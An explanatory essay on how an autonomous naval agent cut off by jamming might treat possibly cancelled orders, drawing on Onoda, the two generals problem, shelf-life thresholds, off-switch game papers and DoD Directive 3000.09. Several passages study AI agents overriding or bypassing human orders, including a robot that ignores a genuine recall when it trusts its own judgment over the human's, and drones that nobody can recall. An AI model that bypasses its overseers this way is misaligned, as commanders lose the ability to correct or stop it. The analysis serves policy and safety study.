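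Forgery is harder because the adversary needs the key, but an order forged with a stolen key would pass every check. A forged cancellation would be especially useful, because the adversary could use it to remove the patrol vessel without firing a shot.

A genuine cancellation can also fail the check. The headquarters may have changed its codes during the jamming, or an officer without the codes may call on an open radio channel. The Modern War Institute's sample order leaves authentication to a separate document, the unit's signal operating instructions, so a unit with an outdated copy could not confirm a real order. An agent that rejects everything it can't verify is safe from forgers who lack a key, but it will also reject these genuine orders. The Navy's European headquarters made that choice in 1967 and lost about three and a half hours, and a Japanese lieutenant who made a similar choice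 in 1945 held out for almost 29 years.

### Hiroo Onoda

Late in the Second World War, the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to Lubang, an island in the Philippines, with orders not to surrender under any circumstances. He kept up his resistance there until 1974 and lived by preying on the islanders (Langbart, 2023, *Onoda of the Jungle*).

Onoda was told repeatedly that the war was over. In October 1945 his group of four saw a leaflet announcing that it had ended on 15 August. They took it for propaganda, reasoning that nobody would still be shooting at them if it were true. Around the end of the year, aircraft dropped a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. The men studied it and decided it was fake. In 1952 they dismissed letters and photographs from their families as a trick. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hiroo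 Onoda, 91, Japan's last WWII holdout* (2014) reports at least four searches, in which relatives appealed to him over loudspeakers.

Yamashita's order was genuine, later than Onoda's own orders and from a higher commander. Under either rule of precedence, it would have ended Onoda's mission in 1945 if he had accepted it as authentic. The only cancellation he did accept came in March 1974, when Yoshimi Taniguchi, the former major who had given him his last instructions, flew to Lubang and read him an order to cease operations. Onoda had convincing proof of Taniguchi's identity, but Taniguchi was by then a bookseller with no authority to command him, and the army in whose name he spoke had not existed for decades.

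Bayes' rule shows why more leaflets did not help. Suppose Onoda put the chance that the war was over at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thought a leaflet was twice as likely to appear if the war was over as if it was still going on. One leaflet would raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Four independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if he suspected that one enemy office was producing all the leaflets, the second, third and fourth would add almost nothing. Taniguchi's visit was stronger evidence because an enemy could hardly have faked it.

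This reading relies on Onoda's own account, which may not be true. Beatrice Trefalt, a scholar of Japan at Monash University, points out that he had newspapers and a transistor radio. The ghostwriter of his memoir later wrote that Onoda had known the war was over. If so, his case is less about the difficulty of authenticating an order than about his unwillingness to accept one. There is little doubt that he caused harm. Islanders accused him and his men of killing up to 30 civilians.

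Either way, his orders had no expiry date, and nobody had arranged how a genuine cancellation would reach him or who could issue it if his superiors were dead. A headquarters could avoid both defects when it sends out an agent. The agent needs at least two separate ways to confirm a cancellation, so that losing one set of codes does not leave it bound to an old order indefinitely.

### What acknowledgements can and cannot achieve

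The headquarters also needs to know which orders the vessel has. One Army format for written orders includes an instruction to acknowledge the message by its reference number. When the headquarters receives an acknowledgement of FRAGORD 3, it knows that the vessel has that order. But the vessel does not know whether its acknowledgement arrived. The headquarters can confirm that it did, but then the headquarters does not know whether the vessel received the confirmation.

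*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes the two generals problem. Two divisions of an army are on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that B received the message. B sends the messenger back to confirm, but then won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived. Each confirmation needs another, so the generals cannot agree to attack even if the messenger gets through every time.

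The proof is by induction. If no messages are delivered, B does not know of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 would be. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no finite number of messages is enough.

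Halpern and Moses explain the result by levels of knowledge. At the first level, everyone knows a fact; at the second, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite exchange can make it common knowledge that the vessel received FRAGORD 3. More generally, they prove that if messages may always fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it.

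Most orders can be carried out without common knowledge. The vessel can stop shadowing as soon as it has FRAGORD 2, whether or not the headquarters knows that it has. If the headquarters wants to wait until the vessel has the order before sending another ship into the area, one acknowledgement is enough. Common knowledge becomes necessary when neither side may act without the other. Suppose the vessel may leave the named ship only if a relief is certain to take over, and the headquarters may send the relief only if the vessel is certain to leave. Any procedure that guarantees neither acts alone will then keep both where they are.

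In practice, a headquarters would send several copies of an order and accept a small risk that none arrives. If it sends five copies and each has an independent 70% chance of arriving, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. This calculation doesn't hold under jamming, because a jammer that stops one copy will probably stop the other four.

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers a different definition of common knowledge for changing situations in which the traditional kind does not arise. This may make such cases easier to analyse, but it does not help the headquarters find out whether its last message got through.

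Halpern and Moses note that if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, and nobody has to send a message. Staff can use this by loading an end time into the agent before the vessel sails. When the OPORD's patrol ends at 1800, the headquarters and the agent both know it, however bad the link is. This works only if the end time is fixed. If the headquarters may extend the patrol by radio, then at 1800 the agent has to consider that it may have missed an extension, and the headquarters cannot be sure that the vessel has stopped.

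## Whether to act on an order that may no longer hold

At 0945 the patrol vessel's agent has nothing to sort. It has an OPORD and one FRAGORD, both genuine and in the right sequence, and the link has been down for 15 minutes. It still has to decide whether to go on shadowing the named ship. It has five broad choices:

- **Continue** with the last order.
- **Hold**, which means staying in the area but going no further with the task.
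- **Withdraw** to area A or to port.
- **Act on intent**, by serving the commander's purpose in a way that the order did not specify.
- **Restore contact**, for example by sailing out of the jammer's range or by transmitting at higher power, which may give away the vessel's position.

### A threshold for carrying on

The simplest comparison is between continuing and stopping. Let p now stand for the chance that the order is current. B is the gain from acting on a valid order, C is the loss from failing to act on one, and H is the harm of acting on a cancelled one. Stopping work on a cancelled order costs nothing. The expected values are:

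Continue: pB − (1 − p)H

Stop: −pC

Continuing is better when pB − (1 − p)H > −pC, which rearranges to:

p > H / (B + C + H)

B and C appear only as a sum because an agent that continues under a valid order both collects B and avoids C.

Suppose B + C = 1 and H = 4 for shadowing, because following a ship against the commander's wishes could start an incident. The agent then needs to be 80% sure the order stands. For patrolling and reporting contacts, suppose B + C = 4 and H = 1, since a few unwanted reports do little damage. The agent then needs to be only 20% sure.

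Each threshold gives a shelf life, the longest time that the agent should go on with a task after its last contact. On a link known to be dead, p is exp(−λt), where λ is again the hourly rate of revisions, and the shelf life is:

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + (B + C)/H)

With one revision every two hours, this comes to about 27 minutes for shadowing and 3 hours 13 minutes for patrol and reporting. The table also includes two cases from the earlier discussion of silence: a link with a 30% prior chance of being dead, and a dead link with revisions twice as frequent.

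| Task | Chance needed | Link known dead | Link possibly dead | Link dead, revisions twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | 80% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Patrol and reporting | 20% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes |

Counting from 0930, the vessel should stop shadowing at 0957, three minutes before the headquarters issues FRAGORD 2. The timing is a coincidence, since the agent would stop at 0957 even if the commander never changed the order. It should keep patrolling and reporting until 1243, well after the link returns. The agent therefore needs a separate shelf life for each task in an order.

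The threshold also helps at 1130, when FRAGORD 3 arrives and the agent learns that it missed an order. The agent should resume shadowing only if it is at least 80% sure that the missing order did not change that task. It has little basis for such confidence, and since the link is working again, it can ask what the order said.

A single risk limit for every task would do worse. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that may refuse commands, includes two simple policies for comparison. One obeys every command, and the other refuses whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed limit. If the patrol vessel's agent refused whenever there was more than a 20% chance that its order was out of date, it would stop both patrolling and shadowing at 0957. With a limit of 80%, it would continue both until 1243.

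### Between continuing and stopping

Acting on the commander's intent can give the agent a better option than either shadowing the ship closely or stopping. Suppose the commander wants to know where the ship is without provoking its crew. Following from 15 miles might keep 60% of the value of shadowing (B + C = 0.6) and cut the harm to 0.5. Close shadowing is then the best choice only while p is above 90%, or for the first 13 minutes. After that the vessel should drop back to 15 miles until about 1105, then stop following.

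Because the commander wants no shadowing at all, this plan would still break FRAGORD 2 for over an hour, though from 15 miles away. It also depends on the agent understanding the purpose correctly, and a language model that misreads the commander's intent could choose a worse course than either continuing or stopping.

The same figures show how much effort to spend on restoring contact. A reliable answer from headquarters would save the agent from one of two mistakes, continuing under a cancelled order or stopping under a valid one. The answer is worth the smaller of (1 − p)H and p(B + C), because without it the agent would choose the mistake with the smaller expected loss. For shadowing, the value is about 0.16 at 0935, when the order is almost certainly still good, peaks at 0.8 at 0957, and falls to about 0.37 by 1130. The agent should therefore try hardest to make contact around the time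 it reaches the threshold, and not wait until its order is almost certainly out of date, when the effort would be wasted.

### Irreversible acts and who sets the values

If the vessel finds that it stopped shadowing too early, it can resume unless it has lost the ship, but it can't take back a shot. An agent that can postpone an irreversible act has to weigh acting now against acting later with better information.

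Suppose the vessel's orders under FRAGORD 1 had been to disable the ship, with B + C = 1 and H = 4 as before. Suppose also that the link is certain to return in an hour, and that waiting would mean a loss of d = 0.1 if the order is valid. Acting now is then better only when p > H/(H + d), which is about 98%, and the shelf life falls from 27 minutes to three. If nobody knows when the link will return, waiting is worth less, and the threshold lies between the earlier one and this one.

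Very large potential harms also shorten an order's shelf life, even when the agent can't wait. If acting on a cancelled order would do 100 times as much harm as acting on a valid one would do good, the shelf life is about 72 seconds, so in practice the agent needs a live link to command to take such an action.

These results are only as reliable as the values used to calculate them. Raising H for shadowing from 4 to 8 cuts the order's shelf life from 27 minutes to 14, and lowering H to 2 extends it to 49. The agent could estimate the values from the text of its orders, but its own opinion of the harm would then determine how long it obeyed. The commander is better placed to set them before the vessel sails, and will answer for the result. But commanders are also biased, because the officer who wants the ship followed will feel the loss of contact with it keenly, while much of the harm from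 an incident may fall on the other crew. Someone outside the operation should probably review H.

### Fixed lost-link behaviours

Designers can avoid most of this calculation by choosing one response in advance. This response is called a lost-link behaviour, and it is what an uncrewed system does when its control link fails. The usual choices are to loiter, to return at once as if every order had expired, or to continue as if orders never expire.

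Returning is sensible where most of the risk comes from being in the area. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* cites a representative of the drone maker KrattWorks, who said its drone can either go home or fly on through the jamming until satellite navigation returns. Losing the link that carries orders is a different failure from losing navigation signals, but it presents a designer with the same choice. If the patrol vessel went home at 0930, it would obey FRAGORD 2 half an hour early and abandon the patrol for no good reason.

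Loitering keeps the system near its task in case the link comes back. This works well for an aircraft circling in empty sky, but it would work badly for a vessel a mile from another country's ship, because the other crew could not tell loitering from shadowing.

Designers who expect jamming will naturally build a weapon to continue its attack after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could adjust their flight and strike after losing the pilot's signal. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators had chosen the final target groups on their screens. A drone that lost its signal was therefore carrying out a decision that a person had made shortly before.

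### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone appears to be much more autonomous. It is small and propeller-driven, carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, and destroys itself in the attack. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets by itself. It probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with images stored on board. Early examples also had a modem, so an operator could control them over the mobile phone network.

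Later V2U drones may have no communication link. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines captured drones, said in September 2025 that he had found a third V2U without a modem, and so without any communication channel. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026), a Russian-language article whose title means "threat of the future", quotes him and adds that jamming cannot stop such a drone because there is nothing to jam. Without a communication channel, its own side cannot recall it either.

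Beskrestnov also described a May 2025 attack by seven V2U drones on vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal treats this account cautiously. If the targets were civilian and the drones selected them, the software may be unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, or its makers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

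In July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) dates the strike to 6 July and says the drone had no connection to its operator. Investigators told International Business Times that people had sent it to the general area, where it picked its own target, probably some propane tanks (*Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable in the wreckage. Beskrestnov has found the V2U's antenna-free design on another Russian drone, the Molniya, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

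Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Ukraine is a party to the war. None of these accounts describes a Russian commander trying to cancel an attack. But whoever launches a drone with no receiver has to estimate p for the whole flight before takeoff. If a flight lasted an hour and orders changed as often as in the invented example, there would be a 39% chance of a revision before impact. Launching would then make sense only if H, the harm of a wrongful strike relative to the good of a rightful one, were below about 1.5. An estimate that low would be hard to defend with civilians nearby.

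Operators can reduce the problem by shortening the part of the flight that nobody controls. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to the target area first. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. But an order can become outdated even during a short gap in control. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The formation that the commander chose no longer exists, although nobody has cancelled the order.

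### When a committed agent should drop a goal

Researchers were asking how firmly a machine should hold to its goals long before anyone built the V2U. In a story by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, a household robot called Willie agrees to fetch a beer, then explains twenty minutes later that it had intended to but decided to do something else. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* and ask whether a machine should ever deny a human "their will or their expressly given order". The two can conflict when an order is stale, as at 1001, when the agent can't both follow FRAGORD 1 and do what the commander wants.

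Willie's fault is a lack of commitment. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out formal conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a later paper on agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions, summarises two kinds of commitment in their theory:

- An agent with a *fanatical* commitment keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable.
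- An agent with a *relativised* commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds.

A fanatical agent on the patrol vessel would shadow the ship until it lost the ship for good. It doesn't treat cancellation as a reason to stop, so it might continue even after receiving FRAGORD 2. Relativised commitment fixes this by adding a reason to stop, such as "the headquarters no longer wants the ship shadowed".

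That condition has a weakness when an order is authentic but old. To stop, the agent has to *believe* that headquarters has changed its mind. At 1001 it puts the chance that FRAGORD 1 still stands at 77%, so on any ordinary reading it does not believe this, and it carries on. The threshold can require the agent to stop even while the order is more likely than not to be valid. A designer could add it to the theory by choosing a condition that the agent can check, such as "p has fallen below 80%".

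An agent must also decide how often to check whether its order still holds. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in 1991 by running agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. An agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points each agent scored.

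Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Bold agents also improved if they interrupted their plans for a few important events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

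This is difficult to apply to the patrol vessel because a Tileworld agent can see a hole vanish, while a cancelled order gives no visible sign. The agent could reconsider FRAGORD 1 every second between 0930 and 0957 and learn nothing about the headquarters except that more time had passed. To handle that kind of doubt, the agent only needs to work out the order's shelf life once and set an alarm. Frequent reconsideration is useful for things the agent can observe, such as the ship turning towards it.

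### Obeying an order and serving its author

Cohen and Levesque's agent checks whether its goal still holds. Another approach is to treat an order as evidence of what the person giving it wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose human gives it an order at every step. The human knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot doesn't know her values, but it can learn about them from her orders. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as how much more reward it earns than it would by always obeying.

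"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot estimates the human's values from all her orders so far and then does whatever serves those values best. On average, it does at least as well as a robot that obeys blindly. It obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. As it learns more, it comes to follow only the orders that are right.

Whether disobeying helps depends on how well the robot models what matters to the human. In simulations, robots whose models included some irrelevant features still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had obeyed. Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) while it checks whether each order, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If many don't,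 the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

It is unclear what erring on the side of obedience means at 1001. In the model, obeying means doing what the human wants now, because a new order arrives at every step, but during jamming no new orders arrive. FRAGORD 1 was reasonable for the situation at 0900, but the proof that an agent should obey a perfectly rational human does not cover following her order an hour later. An agent that still follows FRAGORD 1 is acting against what the commander now wants.

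Only the model's account of learning applies here. If the commander's values stay the same, as the model assumes, the agent can estimate them from its old orders and apply the estimate to what it now sees. That is close to a mathematical version of acting on intent. But the commander may have stopped the shadowing for a reason the agent can't see from the vessel, such as a diplomatic agreement. That reason would be a missing feature, and Milli and colleagues find that a robot's independent judgment can do worse than obedience when features are missing. Their test would also be of little help, because the agent received only two orders before the jamming began.

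### Deferring to someone who cannot answer

A third approach is to work out when an agent should leave the decision to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives a robot three options: act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot, whose objective is to do what is best for her, is uncertain about it.

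If the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot gets the benefit of her knowledge. If the robot thinks that either is possible, waiting is strictly better. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

- the chance that U is positive, times its average value when positive
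- the chance that U is negative, times its average size when negative

For the patrol vessel, continuing is worth B + C more than stopping if the order is valid and H less if it is not. The two quantities are then p(B + C) and (1 − p)H, the same two used to calculate the value of restoring contact. So the agent has most to gain from asking headquarters at 0957, when it is least sure which choice is better.

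If the robot is certain, however, it should wait only if it trusts the human to choose rationally. If it expects her to make mistakes, it has a reason to bypass her. An agent that treated FRAGORD 1 as certainly current would be in this position, and might ignore a genuine recall because it took the recall for a headquarters error. This is a good reason to let p fall with time, whatever the exact rate.

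Human error can also make it a bad idea for an uncertain robot to wait for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Their detailed treatment of errors assumes that the robot's belief about the value of acting follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit for an order that is either valid or cancelled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes that assumption and shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

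Asking for permission helps only if a human can reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly consider a human whose choice is random and unrelated to U, and find that waiting is then never better than the better of acting and stopping. A jammed link has the same effect. If the agent asks for permission and hears nothing, the silence is no evidence of what the commander wants, but an agent programmed to proceed unless told otherwise would treat it as approval. Without a reply, the agent has to use the threshold to choose between acting and stopping.

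A working link doesn't always make deferring best either, because the vessel knows things that headquarters does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to humans and agents who each see only part of the situation. In its main example, an agent helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and the agent knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

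| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she still approves only when she has the new system, but the average payoff rises to 1.75. This is partly because she can now infer from a request that the code is new. If she cannot answer at all, the agent's best average payoff is 0.5.

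Even a perfectly cooperative agent working with a perfectly rational human may do best by sometimes acting without permission, unless one of them already knows everything relevant that the other knows. The agent can always defer if the human has that knowledge, and never needs to defer if the agent has it.

Partial jamming, where a few short messages get through, falls in between. Garber and colleagues find that a larger set of possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but can make the agent defer more or less often. They construct games in which one extra message for the agent to send changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. In other games, the agent waits less when the human has fewer messages available. A code word that lets the vessel report "ship turning towards me" could therefore improve the joint result while making the agent ask permission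 less often. The proofs show that such games exist, but don't establish how common they are.

An old order fits this model poorly because the game lasts a single step, asking carries no penalty, and both sides send their messages after seeing their part of the situation. The headquarters wrote FRAGORD 1 at 0900, before it learned whatever led it to change its mind at 1000. Even if it had told the vessel everything it knew before the jamming began, the vessel would still have lacked that later information.

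## What doctrine and DoD Directive 3000.09 say about lost communications

Army officers dealt with outdated orders and lost radio contact long before planning agents existed, and the Army has doctrine on what they should do. The Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Both offer some guidance for an agent that has lost contact, but neither settles what should happen when headquarters has cancelled an order and the subordinate hasn't heard.

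### When a soldier may depart from an order

Mission command depends on disciplined initiative. The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0, the Army's manual on mission command, describes this as a duty to act on one's own judgment within the commander's intent. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unforeseen or an opportunity has appeared. They then do what best serves the intent and report to their commander as soon as they can. Before acting, they should consider whether the action would further the intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting what other units are doing.

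Under this doctrine, a subordinate who loses contact still needs to see that the situation has changed before reconsidering an order. If the named ship turned for home at 0940, the patrol vessel's agent would have grounds to reconsider the shadowing. At 1001 it has none, because headquarters has changed its mind but nothing around the vessel looks different. A disciplined lieutenant would probably go on shadowing too. The doctrine helps when the situation visibly changes, but much less when the commander drops the plan for reasons the subordinate cannot see.

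The OPORD format in FM 5-0, the Army's manual on planning and orders, ends with a paragraph on command and signal. This paragraph covers how units will communicate and the succession of command, meaning who takes over if the commander dies or cannot command. A headquarters could prepare for lost communications by using this paragraph in the patrol vessel's OPORD to put the vessel under the task group commander whenever the headquarters is out of reach. The agent would then have someone to ask at 0945, provided that short-range radio still worked. But a headquarters cut off by jamming, unlike a dead commander, is still issuing orders, so two people could end up commanding the vessel at once.

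### What does not carry over to software

ADP 6-0 lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A headquarters can send an agent the commander's intent and a mission order as text, but competence, trust and shared understanding come largely from the years officers spend in the same institution.

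A commander who gives a lieutenant freedom to act has usually watched that lieutenant train. The lieutenant has also learned from briefings and rehearsals what worries the commander, even if no order mentions it. An agent built on a commercial language model was trained mostly on text that the Army did not choose, and a software update may change how it interprets the same order. Testing can make up for part of this, because engineers can put an agent through thousands of simulated communications failures, far more than any lieutenant will experience. However, they can only test the kinds of failure they think to simulate.

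If twenty vessels running the same model lose contact, they may also all misread an ambiguous order in the same way at the same moment, whereas twenty lieutenants will read it in different ways and some will get it right.

A lieutenant who departs from an order must also be ready to justify the decision, since military law punishes disobedience. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, so its designers have to make it cautious about departing from orders. They can at least make it follow the reporting part of the doctrine exactly, by having it record when and why it departed from an order and send the record when the link returns.

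### The clause that disappeared

DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel does not.

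Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's first version, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage new targets. It could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version on 25 January 2023 and dropped the clause. It does not appear in the matching paragraph, 1.2.d.(1), or in the rules on testing, the guidelines for senior review or the glossary.

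| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications | It must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
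| Defensive autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed installations and platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Systems that are not weapons | No general exclusion | Expressly excluded |

When the new version came out, an official speaking on background called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). This view has some merit for lost communications. A weapon that picks its own targets when its link fails is working as an autonomous weapon, and the 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode intended to work that way. A weapon with such a mode generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The 2012 clause was a condition for using the ordinary approval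 process, not an absolute ban, so a weapon that failed to meet it could still go to senior review.

The change matters more for weapons that select new targets by accident. The 2012 directive told designers to minimise failures in general, but it required them to prevent a semi-autonomous weapon from selecting new targets when it lost its link. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to do, so a weapon that fired on the wrong boat during jamming could still count as semi-autonomous. Its error would be a "failure", and the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes of failures. Designers must minimise failures, which the glossary explains as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

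### Time, area and the duty to stop

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) is the closest the current directive comes to a lost-link rule. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon can't do so, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. Without a link, it can't get that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

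Suppose the patrol vessel is armed, and at 0900 an operator orders it to destroy a particular uncrewed enemy boat inside area B before 1000. The vessel must break off the attack if the boat leaves area B at 0950, or if the vessel hasn't destroyed it by 1000. The vessel can apply both limits without a message from the headquarters, as long as it has a reliable clock and position.

The effect of these limits depends on the operator's choices. The directive sets no maximum time, so an operator who expected a long chase could allow the attack to continue until 1800. If headquarters cancelled the attack at 1000, nothing in the paragraph would stop it.

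The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which for an uncrewed vessel would surely include jamming. The tests have to show that the weapon functions as anticipated, so a vessel that behaved erratically without its link would fail, but one that reliably carried on with its last order for nine hours could still pass if its designers had anticipated that.

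The "governable" principle is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020 and repeats in the directive. It requires engineers to build AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it requires a way to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show "unintended behavior". It does not specify who would deactivate a system that no signal can reach. An onboard monitor could do it, but a monitor that looks for malfunctions would find none in a vessel carrying out its last order as its designers intended.

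### A target selected, then cancelled

In another case, the same armed vessel has permission to attack until 1800. The operator selects the enemy boat at 0900, headquarters cancels the attack at 1000, and jamming blocks the cancellation. The vessel finds the boat at 1040.

An attack at 1040 would have complied with the 2012 clause, because an authorised operator had previously selected the target. It would also have fit the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which refers to targets that "have been selected by an operator". The attack would have fallen within the time and area the operator set, and the vessel would have been behaving as its designers intended.

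Whether the directive requires designers to guard against this attack depends on its definition of an unintended engagement. The glossary's definition covers any attack on a person or thing that the commander or operator did not mean to target, but it does not specify when they must have had the intention. The commander wanted the boat destroyed at 0900 but no longer does at 1040, so the definition does not settle whether the attack is unintended.

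The directive accepts weapons that nobody can recall after launch, which is the case for counting the commander's intention at 0900. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance from the operator. If cancelling an order always made the attack unintended, any of these missiles could become an unintended attack while in flight.

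The case for 1040 comes from the definition of failure. If jamming stops a vessel from receiving a recall it was designed to receive, the vessel has lost an intended function. The result is an attack the commander no longer wants, which is the kind of outcome the directive exists to prevent. This seems the better reading for a vessel that stays out for hours, although the text does not require it.

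The longer a system is out of contact, the more likely it is that its orders have changed. If headquarters revises an order every two hours on average, as in the earlier calculations, the chance of a revision is about 4% during a five-minute missile flight and about 95% during six hours without contact. The directive applies the same definitions to both cases and leaves it to whoever sets the time limit to account for the difference.

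### What the directive leaves out

The patrol vessel in the invented example has orders to watch and follow, and it might be unarmed. If it is, DoD Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it, because paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms. The paragraph also excludes cyberspace capabilities, autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, mines, and several kinds of munition. An unarmed vessel could therefore start a crisis by following a foreign warship at close range under a cancelled order without violating the directive.

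The exclusions also exempt most of the agents the department now uses. Agents that search the US Code are not weapon systems. The agents that Army Cyber Command runs on its networks probably fall under the exclusion for cyberspace, even though they can act as well as advise. Drawing a line somewhere is practical, because having three of the department's most senior officials review every small surveillance drone would bring the process to a halt. Other rules still apply to an unarmed vessel, such as those on avoiding collisions, but those rules do not cover how to determine which orders are current.

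A planning agent aboard an armed vessel is harder to classify. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which covers a weapon and the equipment needed to operate it. An agent that steers the vessel into range and decides when to fire would surely count. An agent ashore that only recommends targets to a person might not, although its recommendation could determine what the weapon hits.

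*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the "AI-enabled kill chain" as itself a weapon system. The term refers to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike. Under that definition, the department would have a harder time arguing that a targeting agent was only office software. The definition would still not cover the unarmed patrol vessel, which does harm by being in the wrong place.

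Even an armed vessel may not need senior review for its defensive weapons. The 2023 text exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vessels from attack, provided they engage equipment and not people. "Operator-supervised" means that the weapon is designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A defensive gun could meet this definition when the vessel sails and still have no effective supervisor from 0930 to 1130. The exemption depends on design and intended use, and has no separate rule for times when the supervisor cannot reach the gun.

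In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would make notice of such waivers a requirement of federal law. That would make exceptions easier to trace, but it would not change what a weapon does when it loses its communications link.

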